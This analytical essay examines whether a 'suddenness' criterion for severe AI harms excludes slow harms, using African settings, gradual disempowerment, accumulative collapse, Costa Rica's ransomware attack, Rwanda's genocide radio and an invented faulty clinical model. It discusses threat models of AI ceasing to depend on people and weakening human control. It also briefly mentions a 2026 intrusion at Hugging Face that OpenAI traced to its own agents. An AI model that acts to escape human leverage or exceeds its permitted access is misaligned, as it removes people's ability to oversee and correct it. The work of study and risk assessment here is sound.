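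Ozone depletion is the best-known case of institutions acting on a slow harm. As Chin recounts, scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators and air conditioners, might destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out such chemicals, and it took effect in 1989. That response took thirteen to fifteen years, which would have been far too slow for an epidemic but was fast enough to prevent much of the damage. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were within reach. The discovery in 1985 of a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica also gave the problem a visible event.

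Institutions sometimes use the time that a slow harm gives them, so an evaluator has to estimate how likely this is in each case. The evaluator could use the implementation discounts that Ireri and colleagues recommend for weak states. But they recommend these discounts for threats that already count as severe, whereas an evaluator would have to apply one to a slow harm before deciding whether to exclude it.

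### When slow change removes the ability to respond

The premise that slow harm leaves time to respond assumes that people can still act later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose that ability without any sudden takeover by AI. A follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, summarises the core idea that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because people are extremely useful to them, so they will probably serve people less well once AI can do the same work.

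Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI systems do most of the work, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs its citizens with a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and tends to be less responsive to its people. In culture, harmful ideas have always needed human followers, which limited how destructive they could become, but AI systems could spread such ideas without human followers.

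The same changes weaken the usual means of resistance. A strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force might carry it out. People could still vote, but officials who relied on AI to draft and interpret laws might have little control over what happened next.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might notice a slow harm and still fail to stop it. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from military rivals. Early results may also look good. In a simplified model from the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated every task. A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from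 poverty but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

A slow harm can leave less time to respond than it seems to, because the response may take longer the later it starts. Suppose people will lose the ability to change course in year 20, and an effective response takes five years. A government can start as late as year 15. But suppose each year of delay adds a year to the response. A response that starts in year t then takes 5 + t years and finishes in year 5 + 2t, so the government has to start by year 7.5. After that it could no longer finish in time, even though people would still be able to change course for about twelve more years.

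*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model in which humans gain from trading with an AI that needs them, but those gains fall to zero as the AI's dependence ends. Mutual benefit protects people only while the AI's dependence on them, together with what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that humans need. Control of chips and data centres would preserve some leverage, though mainly for the people who held that control. Laws could protect everyone else if they remained binding, but once humans had lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself could enforce them.

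### What critics of gradual disempowerment say

These arguments show what would follow if AI stopped depending on people, but not that it will. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary, calls the economic part "unconvincing as stated", but says a version without power-seeking AI deserves some consideration. One natural objection is that people could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes from them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way. They distinguish this "relative" disempowerment, in which people prosper but lose influence, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The objection is much stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

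In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues treats people as passive. It includes many feedback loops that speed up the loss of influence and hardly any that slow it down. But new technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union may cope with the disruption better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

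This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a weaker reason to think that people would prevent it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could let a state suppress unrest before it spread. The outcome depends largely on when people resist. Skilled workers can organise effectively while their employers still need them, so early resistance would have a much better chance.

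Evidence from current use of AI can't settle the question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models, but it distinguishes these individual cases from the more permanent and structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI. This intermediate stage would give institutions a chance to act, if they recognised it.

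The scenario remains speculative, but it shows that slow harms don't always leave time to respond. An evaluator has to check whether the ability to respond will last as long as the harm does.

### Pressure that builds slowly and breaks suddenly

Some harms have both a slow phase and a fast one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

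Suppose a country's power grid, banks and public services can together absorb a shock of size 100, and that AI-related disruptions reduce this limit by 6 a year. In year 5 the limit is 70, and a shock of 50 does little lasting damage. In year 9 the limit is 46, and the same shock brings the system down. Someone who looked only at the final shock would see nothing unusual about it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Disinformation has destroyed much of the public's trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given hackers new ways to attack. None of these problems is fatal alone, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

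Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread worldwide, but societies recovered from it, so it gives little support to the idea that a collapse would be permanent. Permanence matters less for the suddenness criterion, since a collapse that killed thousands of people would be severe even if the survivors later rebuilt.

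The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as a strength, because it encourages people to monitor how risks combine and look for early signs of instability. But she doesn't say what level of disruption is critical, and she acknowledges that such monitoring needs significant development. Until someone can estimate how close a system is to its limit, evaluators have a reason to watch disruptions build up but can't tell when the build-up has become dangerous.

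An evaluator has to decide which phase to apply the criterion to. The choice is easy for a dam that decays for decades, because the decay hurts nobody until the dam fails. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose jobs and savings throughout the build-up. If the evaluator counts from the first of these losses, the harm takes more than a decade and looks slow, but most of the damage follows within weeks or months of the blackout.

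The criterion should judge the break, since that is when the harm grows faster than hospitals and governments can respond. But evaluators should also study how the limit falls beforehand. In the example with a shock of 50, a government that kept the limit above 50 would prevent the collapse without predicting the shock. A falling limit already fits the taxonomy as a growing vulnerability. Ireri and colleagues use vulnerability mainly to compare places, but an evaluator could also measure how it changes over time in one place.

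The but-for test can miss harm that several AI models cause together. Suppose a system can withstand a shock of up to 100, and five models each lower that limit by 15, leaving it at 25. A shock of 50 would then bring the system down. If any one of the models had never existed, the limit would be 40 and the system would still collapse, but it would survive if none of them had existed. An evaluator who tests one model at a time could therefore clear all five.

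Gradual disempowerment may never involve a sudden change. If people lose influence steadily, there is no fast phase for the criterion to apply to, even if the outcome is worse than any blackout.

### Do slow harms need different tests?

To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions it makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes from it. Nobody can measure these by testing a model before release. Chin adds that developers can do little about this kind of risk at the source, because AI is valuable for its ability to do many kinds of work. Most of the effort has to go into how society adopts it.

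But many slow harms come from one model repeating the same mistake, which evaluators can test for in the usual way. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports an example from a UN scientific panel, which found that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

Suppose clinics use a model for 20 million medical translations a year. If one translation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and one in 100 of those errors kills a patient, 200 people die each year, or 2,000 in ten years. The deaths are scattered across thousands of clinics, so nobody may notice a pattern. But an evaluator who checked 10,000 translations before release could expect to find about ten dangerous errors, however slowly the deaths would accumulate.

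Ireri and colleagues want more tests of this kind, partly because only about 1% of global health data comes from African countries. They leave out slow harms on the grounds that these need other methods, but that reason applies to changes in a whole economy, not to a faulty translation.

### The complaint from Africa

Orembo, who serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, separates "model risks" from "deployment risks". Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people testing it. Deployment risks arise when institutions use a system among particular people. For example, a credit-scoring system may quietly exclude informal workers from loans, or an automated welfare system may stop someone's payments and offer no way to appeal. Orembo describes these harms as "slow violence" and thinks they get too little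 attention in global work on AI safety.

The criticism is also that safety rules assume certain institutions exist. Publishing a report on a system's failures helps where journalists read it, courts hear complaints and regulators can impose fines, but it may change nothing where these institutions are missing.

Orembo criticises the global agenda rather than Ireri and colleagues, who share much of this concern. The taxonomy is meant to correct one blind spot, but its suddenness criterion still excludes many of the harms that Orembo wants evaluators to see.

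Some slow harms might be excluded even if evaluators ignored speed. Workers who can't get loans suffer a serious loss, but it probably wouldn't reach the scale threshold of 5% of GDP or thousands of deaths. Deadly translation errors, by contrast, can meet that threshold and fail only on suddenness.

Ireri and colleagues could best reply that the label sets priorities for testing and doesn't rank harms by moral importance. An emergency department also treats some patients before others without implying that those who wait matter less.

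This reply is sound within limits, but the paper makes it harder to accept. Ireri and colleagues describe severity itself as a function of how concentrated a harm is, and "severity" sounds like a judgement about how bad the harm is. A label such as "priority for rapid-onset testing" would avoid that implication. They also stress that safety tests influence deployment decisions. A government told that a model has no severe risks in African settings may reasonably assume that this rules out a fault that kills 200 patients a year. Also, patients who wait in an emergency department eventually see a doctor, but nobody may ever test for the slow harms.

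### Three possible repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the suddenness criterion and rely on the scale threshold and amplification. The translation errors would then count, but so would almost any persistent fault, because deaths at a steady rate eventually reach any total. A fault that kills 20 people a year kills 2,000 in a century. Evaluators would therefore still need a time limit, such as ten years, and any limit would be arbitrary. They would also have to consider many more risks with the same small budgets.

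The criterion could also accept irreversibility as an alternative to suddenness, much as OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" condition does. A slow harm would then count if nobody could stop or reverse it. This would include gradual disempowerment, at least in versions that end in mass deaths or economic ruin, and would add fewer cases than dropping the criterion. However, evaluators may not be able to tell in advance when a social change will become irreversible. The change would also exclude slow harms that people could stop but don't. For example, it would exclude the famine in Somalia, because aid could have saved lives throughout.

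The third repair is to assess fast and slow harms separately, and to treat both as potentially severe. Kasirzadeh proposes something similar for the governance of existential risk. Central bodies would oversee the development of advanced AI and prepare for emergencies, while a network of other bodies would monitor sectors such as finance and health and share data on how problems combine. The assessment of slow harms could also measure things that a count of deaths or dollars misses, such as human influence over economic decisions.

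The table applies each repair to three slow harms, assuming that AI was a necessary cause of each.

| Repair | Translation errors that kill 2,000 people in ten years | A famine that aid could stop | Gradual disempowerment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop suddenness | Included | Included | Only if it causes mass deaths or economic loss | Many more risks to assess, and an arbitrary time limit |
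| Add irreversibility | Excluded, because correcting the model stops the deaths | Excluded | Only if it causes mass deaths or economic loss | Hard to judge in advance, and misses neglected harms |
| Separate tracks | Included | Included | Included, with its own measures | Two sets of staff and methods, and possible gaps between them |

Separate tracks for sudden and slow harms cost the most to run but exclude the fewest harms. The main danger is that the slow track is formally set up but does little. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied gave politicians little reason to fund prevention, and a body that watches for gradual change would have few dramatic successes to show voters. It would need a budget that didn't compete each year with emergency work.

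Few African countries could staff two such tracks alone. Orembo suggests a regional safety institute under the African Union, much like the task force that Wiaterek and colleagues propose. It would work with civil society groups, which often learn of harms from deployed systems long before those harms appear in official reports. This would help with slow harms, because a local clinic or charity may notice three unexplained deaths while a national database shows nothing.

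Harms should be divided between the tracks by how they can be assessed, not by how quickly they occur. Evaluators who already test a model's medical advice can check its translations with little extra work, even though deaths from translation errors would take years to accumulate. Those working on the slow track can then concentrate on problems that testing a single model won't reveal, such as a power grid's declining ability to absorb shocks, and pass their findings to the people who plan for blackouts.

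## Applying the test to AI threats

Evaluators who divide harms into a fast track and a slow track need a procedure that would lead two of them to roughly the same answer. The suddenness criterion can provide one if an assessor answers five questions about a particular harm in a particular country:

1. How does the damage grow: all at once, at a steady rate or by doubling?
2. What warning comes before the first damage, and who receives it?
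3. Who has to detect the harm and decide what to do?
4. How long do they need, from the first damage until the response takes effect?
5. How much harm has occurred by then?

The fifth answer determines the result. If the harm has reached the threshold by the time the response takes effect, it is large enough to count and too fast for that country's response. The threshold is the one Ireri and colleagues recommend: "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries, taken here as 2,000, or a loss of 5% of GDP.

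An assessor can also use the threshold to calculate a deadline. A harm that affects r people a day reaches a threshold of M people after M/r days. A harm that starts with H₀ people and doubles every D days reaches it after D × log₂(M/H₀) days. If M is 2,000, a harm that affects 50 people every day reaches the threshold in 40 days, and one that starts with 50 people and doubles weekly reaches it in about 37.

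Comparing response time with onset time fails for any harm that continues until someone ends it, although it would be simpler. Suppose a customs system stops working and the country loses the same amount every day until engineers repair it. The first 80% of the loss takes 40 days if the repair takes 50, and 400 days if the repair takes 500. Onset time is always shorter than response time, so every such outage would count as sudden. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

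### Where the answers come from

Ireri and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting as a first step that takes few resources. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past events, looks at how they usually turned out, and then adjusts for what is new about AI. This helps correct the common tendency to expect the best case, but it works badly when there are few similar events. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, so an assessor can find many records of how long officials took to respond to outbreaks, but far fewer records of harm from AI.

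Where there are no records, an assessor can ask experts for probabilities and give more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues suggest that AI specialists, who may be abroad, estimate what a model can do, while local health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate what would happen next. The second group is better placed to answer most of the five questions.

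On the third question, Chatham House points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, so a health ministry may depend on a foreign developer to discover what went wrong. The fourth question needs care because a response can arrive in time and still not work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) classify cases in which people lose control of an AI system by severity and by "persistence", or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. An assessor should count a response as effective only when the harm stops or slows.

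### A cyberattack on public services

In April 2022, the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. By the early hours of 18 April, the attack had disabled the digital tax service and the customs system, according to Q Costa Rica's *Conti's Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era*, a reprint of a WIRED report. Conti then tried to break into other public bodies almost every day until 2 May. It targeted 27 in all and badly affected nine.

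The government had some warning but wasted it. Americas Quarterly's *The Dramatic Cyberattack That Put Latin America on Alert* reports that someone spotted the breach two days before Jorge Mora, the country's top official for digital governance, heard about it from an international monitor. Mora said the people who knew "thought they could take care of it internally". He had a team of five, no budget left and three weeks until a new government took office.

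Some parts of the response took much longer than others. Within about a week, Mora's team could detect new breaches early and start to contain them, using systems and staff lent by other countries and companies. Mora also credited two practice exercises held between 2019 and 2021, a kind of preparation Chatham House recommends. Importers got a manual form after ten days, but the forms took days to process. The new president declared a national emergency three weeks after the attack began.

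The losses continued for much longer. Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, estimate them at about $30 million a day for 56 days, a total of about $1.6 billion, or 2.3% of GDP. On these figures, 5% of Costa Rica's GDP was about $3.5 billion, so losses at that rate would have taken about 116 days to reach the threshold.

The total appears to be a daily estimate multiplied by the number of days, so it depends heavily on the daily figure. Q Costa Rica gives local estimates ranging from $38 million a day to $125 million over 48 hours. The higher rate, sustained for 56 days, would come to $3.5 billion, which is at the threshold. But that rate probably didn't last 56 days, because the manual form allowed some imports to resume, and some trade was delayed, not lost. The World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale* gives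 "up to 2.4% of GDP", which is close to the lower estimate. In June 2022, the credit-rating agency Moody's still expected the government's deficit to stay near its earlier forecast of 4.8% of GDP (*Government of Costa Rica*, 2022). This suggests that the attack did limited damage to public finances, though a deficit doesn't measure private losses.

On 31 May, a second group attacked the public health service. By 6 June, the service had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, about 7% of the total. Leandro Ulloa (2023), in *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas*, describes how one hospital switched to paper records and kept its emergency department and wards open. The main patient record, laboratory and pharmacy systems came back within the next three months. Three days after the attack, Costa Rica's ombudsman was still asking whether the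 health service had a contingency plan (Defensoría de los Habitantes, *Defensoría preocupada por afectación en servicios de salud*, 2022).

The health service had six weeks' warning from the attack on the finance ministry and had begun to install protective software, but every infected device at the hospital either lacked it or had an out-of-date version. As with the Slammer worm, the attack on the health service was too fast to stop once it began, but there had been time to prepare.

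The Costa Rican attacks are a small reference class, and an assessor would have to adjust any estimate based on them for an African country. Repairs might take longer where fewer specialists are available, and a failure in one service can spread to others that depend on it. But an attack would disrupt a ministry less if it still does most of its work on paper. Costa Rica was exposed partly because so much of its tax and customs work was digital.

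AI could also change the timing of attacks. Conti attacked one institution after another, so defenders could use what they learned from the first breaches to block later ones. If an AI system had attacked all 27 institutions on the same night, a response that took a week would have come too late for all of them. An assessor who relied on Costa Rica's daily losses without considering this would probably underestimate the threat.

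### A deliberately released pathogen

Doctors and health officials can respond to an attack with a pathogen before anyone identifies the attacker. In 1984, members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Investigators took about a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate, but doctors could treat patients in the meantime. The relevant delay is the time until health officials recognise an unusual outbreak and act to contain it.

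Suppose a release infects 50 people, infections double every week, and one in five infected people dies. The outbreak is on course for 2,000 deaths once it has infected 10,000 people, which takes 7 × log₂(10,000/50), or about 53 days. The deaths come later, but a response after day 53 can prevent them only if there is an effective treatment.

Under the 7-1-7 target, public health agencies aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day and complete the first response measures within another seven. In the example, a country that took the full 15 days would have about 220 infections and 44 deaths, if those measures stopped the spread. Guinea took about twelve weeks to identify Ebola in 2014. In that time, infections in the example would double 12 times, to about 205,000, and cause about 41,000 deaths. The same release is therefore severe and sudden in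 a country that detects outbreaks as slowly as Guinea did, but not in one that meets the target.

The estimate for the slow country is probably too high, because people avoid contact once they see others dying. But an attacker could release a pathogen in several places at once. Nigeria stopped Ebola by tracing the contacts of a single traveller, which would be much harder with five separate outbreaks. An assessor should therefore ask how many outbreaks the country's tracing teams can handle at the same time, as well as how quickly they can start.

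### Generated incitement to mass violence

The best-studied precedent for incitement through a new channel is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station that encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority. The 1994 genocide killed an estimated 800,000 to 1 million people in about 100 days. At an average of at least 8,000 deaths a day, it would have passed a threshold of 2,000 deaths in about six hours.

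The genocide followed months of warning. RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993, and in January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers reported a plan to kill Tutsi. The killing began on 7 April. On 21 April, the UN Security Council voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers, and it didn't approve a larger force until 17 May, 40 days after the killing began. Rwanda's government couldn't be relied on to respond, because it was organising the killing. The third question therefore has to include whether the people responsible for stopping the harm want it to stop.

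*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much the broadcasts contributed to the violence. Hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to others nearby, so Yanagizawa-Drott could compare villages that differed mainly in whether they could receive the station. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to RTLM. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and he estimates that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Poor internet access may therefore give people little protection from AI-generated incitement, because neighbours who receive it can draw others into violence.

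Yanagizawa's earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict* attributed about 9% of the genocide, or at least 45,000 Tutsi deaths, to the station.

Other researchers doubt that the effect was so large. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence* summarises an article that questions whether the broadcasts caused listeners to take part. One problem is that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, and many of them may not have listened. FIRE has an interest in the answer because it campaigns for free speech, but the problem is real. More accurate data also show no significant link between coverage and participation, although violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage.

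If that later pattern is right, the broadcasts affected the speed of the violence more than its scale. AI-generated incitement might then shorten the time police have to act, even if it doesn't increase the number of people willing to kill. That would matter a great deal for suddenness, but a study that counted only perpetrators wouldn't measure that effect.

Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, questions the common view that radio sparked the genocide. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* summarises his main argument as being that radio messages matter only "in a broader context of violence", and notes that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's can't disprove it. The estimate compares villages within a country where soldiers and militias were already killing people, so it can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in a country at peace.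 An assessor should therefore use Rwanda as a precedent only where armed groups are already prepared to act.

Rwanda also shows how much the but-for test can exclude. Even if RTLM really caused 10% of the violence, the other 90% was far above the threshold, so an AI system that played the same part in a future genocide would fail the test.

Rwanda's death rate was also exceptional. Violence at the rate of Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis, about 20 deaths a day, would take 100 days to kill 2,000 people. Police, mediators and telephone companies would have a realistic chance to act before then, although more people would die with each day of delay.

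### One faulty model in 1,000 clinics

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI's programme for 1,000 African clinics is a useful setting for the fourth threat, because clinics that use the same model are exposed to the same faults. The fault and figures below are invented.

Suppose each clinic sees 50 patients a day, 50,000 in total, and an update makes the model treat a sign of severe illness in children as harmless. One patient in 100 has the sign, so the model gives dangerous advice 500 times a day. Staff follow the advice half the time, and one in five of the children affected dies or is gravely injured. That is 50 children a day, so the total reaches 2,000 on day 40.

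Each clinic has only one such case every 20 days on average. A nurse who works where malaria and pneumonia already kill children would probably see nothing unusual. But if the 1,000 clinics normally have 200 such cases a week between them, the fault raises the total to 550, which someone with access to all the reports could notice within a week or two. The harm is highly concentrated in time but spread across so many clinics that staff at any single clinic cannot see it.

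The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows how this can happen with far fewer sites. It gave massive overdoses to six patients at hospitals in the United States and Canada over 19 months, from June 1985 to January 1987. Only 11 machines were in use, yet hospitals didn't always learn about accidents elsewhere, and the manufacturer at first thought the machine couldn't have caused them. The overdoses were far too few to qualify as severe harm.

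A fault in a shared AI model should be easier to correct. Once the developer knows about it, staff can withdraw the update from every online clinic within hours, so detection takes up nearly all the response time. If the sign occurred in only one patient in 1,000, the fault would harm five children a day and take 400 days to reach the threshold. A country that reviewed its clinics' results every few months would then have time to find it.

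### Tracing the delay through a control loop

Ireri and colleagues recommend using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find where such delays come from. This method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, had earlier investigated the Therac-25 accidents.

The analyst first defines the hazard, here a sick child who doesn't receive treatment. The analyst then maps the control loops, each of which has a decision-maker, a way to carry out decisions and feedback on the results. In the clinic, a nurse reads the model's advice, decides on treatment and learns from later visits whether it worked. In a wider loop, the health ministry and the developer decide whether clinics should keep using the model and learn about its effects from clinic reports.

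The analyst then looks for decisions that would be dangerous if someone made them, failed to make them, or made them at the wrong time. For example, the ministry might suspend the model too late, or suspend it without warning in clinics that have come to depend on it. Finally, the analyst asks why these errors could happen. The nurse gets no feedback when a child dies at home. An order to suspend the model doesn't reach a clinic that is offline. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time, so such failures can be routine.

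Suppose clinics report once a month and a committee reviews the reports a month later. If the fault appears just after one set of reports, the committee may not see it until day 60, when it has harmed 3,000 children. This process is too slow for a harm with a deadline of 40 days, even if nobody makes a mistake or breaks a rule. Weekly reports and reviews would reduce the delay to about 14 days and the number of children harmed to 700.

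STPA doesn't supply these times, so the assessor has to add them from exercises or records. It also takes a lot of work, and its results depend on how well the analyst knows the system. Ireri and colleagues therefore suggest starting with simpler assessments when money is short and doing more detailed ones only for risks that could cross the threshold.

### How likely is the safeguard to work?

An assessor can calculate the "implementation probability" discount that Ireri and colleagues recommend by estimating the chance of success for each step of a safeguard separately. In the clinic example, suppose the reports have an 80% chance of revealing the fault, the ministry then has a 70% chance of ordering a suspension, and clinics have a 60% chance of obeying. If these chances are independent, the safeguard works about 34% of the time.

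The steps often won't be independent. A long power cut could stop clinics from both sending reports and receiving the order, so the analyst should look for causes that several steps share. The analyst should also avoid counting the same weakness twice. If the response time has already been lengthened because the ministry is slow, the discount should cover only the chance that the ministry never acts.

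The average result can mislead too. Suppose the fault causes 1,000 injuries and deaths if a safeguard stops it on day 20, and 5,000 if the safeguard fails and the fault continues until day 100. If the safeguard has a 34% chance of working, the expected toll is about 3,640, which is not close to either outcome. It is more useful to report that the harm stays below the threshold in about a third of cases and far exceeds it in the rest.

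The discount should also depend on who operates the safeguard. If the developer can withdraw a faulty update without the ministry's help, the state's weakness affects the result much less. But the developer may hesitate for other reasons, such as the consequences of admitting the fault.

### Response times in two incidents from 2026

Two recent incidents give some idea of how long information about an AI-related breach can take to reach the people who need it. Neither came near a threshold for severe harm, so they are evidence only about response time.

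The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. The other incident was access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

The nine-day interval ended when OpenAI identified the source, and the 84-day interval ended when the government was informed. Neither is a complete response time, since people may contain a breach before they know who caused it, or need more time after they find out. Two incidents are also too few to show what is typical.

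But the intervals are long enough to matter, because the faulty clinical model would harm 450 children in nine days and 4,200 in 84. A health ministry that waited 84 days for a developer's report would miss the 40-day deadline by more than six weeks, even if it acted the day the report arrived. For a harm that a ministry can't detect by itself, the answer to the fourth question should therefore include the developer's reporting time.

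### The results for the four threats

The following table uses Costa Rica's losses for the cyberattack and the invented figures for the pathogen and the clinical model. For incitement, the slower rate comes from Côte d'Ivoire and the faster one from Rwanda.

| Question | Cyberattack on public services | Released pathogen | Incitement to mass violence | Faulty clinical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
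| How does the damage grow? | About $30 million a day until repair | Infections double weekly from 50 | 20 to 8,000 deaths a day | 50 deaths or grave injuries a day |
| What warning exists? | Two days, which officials wasted | None | Months of threats and broadcasts | None |
| Who detects and decides? | Ministry staff and national government | Clinics, laboratories and health ministry | Police, national government and foreign states | Clinics, health ministry and developer |
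| When does it reach the threshold? | Day 116 | Day 53 | Between six hours and 100 days | Day 40 |
| How long does the response take? | 56 days | 15 days on target, at least 84 at Guinea's speed | More than 40 days in Rwanda | Up to 60 days with monthly reports |
| How much harm occurs by then? | 2.3% of GDP | 44 deaths, or about 41,000 | About 800 deaths in 40 days, or hundreds of thousands | Up to 3,000 deaths or grave injuries |
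| Is it severe and sudden? | No | Only where detection is slow | At Rwanda's pace, but not at the slower one if a response works by day 100 | Yes, if the committee finds the fault after day 40 |

The table leaves out the amplification condition. This condition should be easiest to meet for the clinical model, because the fault is in the AI system itself. It is hardest to meet for incitement, since people have organised mass violence with radios, leaflets and speeches.

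Small changes in the assumptions can alter the results. The cyberattack would qualify if repairs took four months instead of two, and the clinical fault would no longer qualify if clinics reported weekly. An assessor should therefore give a range for each answer and say which answer matters most. For the pathogen and the clinical model, the time to detection matters most.

### Are AI harms likely to take months?

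Ireri and colleagues remark that harms from AI are more likely to be spread over months than concentrated in single incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their own criterion, but the four threats give it some support. Costa Rica's losses accumulated over eight weeks, Rwanda's genocide lasted about 100 days, and both invented cases take more than five weeks to reach the threshold. However, a single incident, such as a cyberattack, a release or a faulty update, can still do its damage over months. The two incidents of 2026 were brief, but they were too minor to show how a severe harm would develop.

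Ireri and colleagues can keep both the remark and the criterion if "sudden" means too fast for the institutions that have to respond. The clinical fault takes 40 days to reach the threshold, which few people would call sudden, but a committee that needs 60 days can't stop it in time. If "sudden" means a visible break with the past, they have to give up one or the other, because a nurse who sees one extra death every 20 days wouldn't notice a break.

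The capacity reading still excludes some harms that take months. If the fault harmed five children a day, a ministry with quarterly reviews could find it after several hundred cases, and the harm would never qualify. Evaluators could test the remark by recording, for each serious AI incident, when the damage began, how it accumulated and when someone first noticed. Most incident reports that give only a date and a total would be useless for this.
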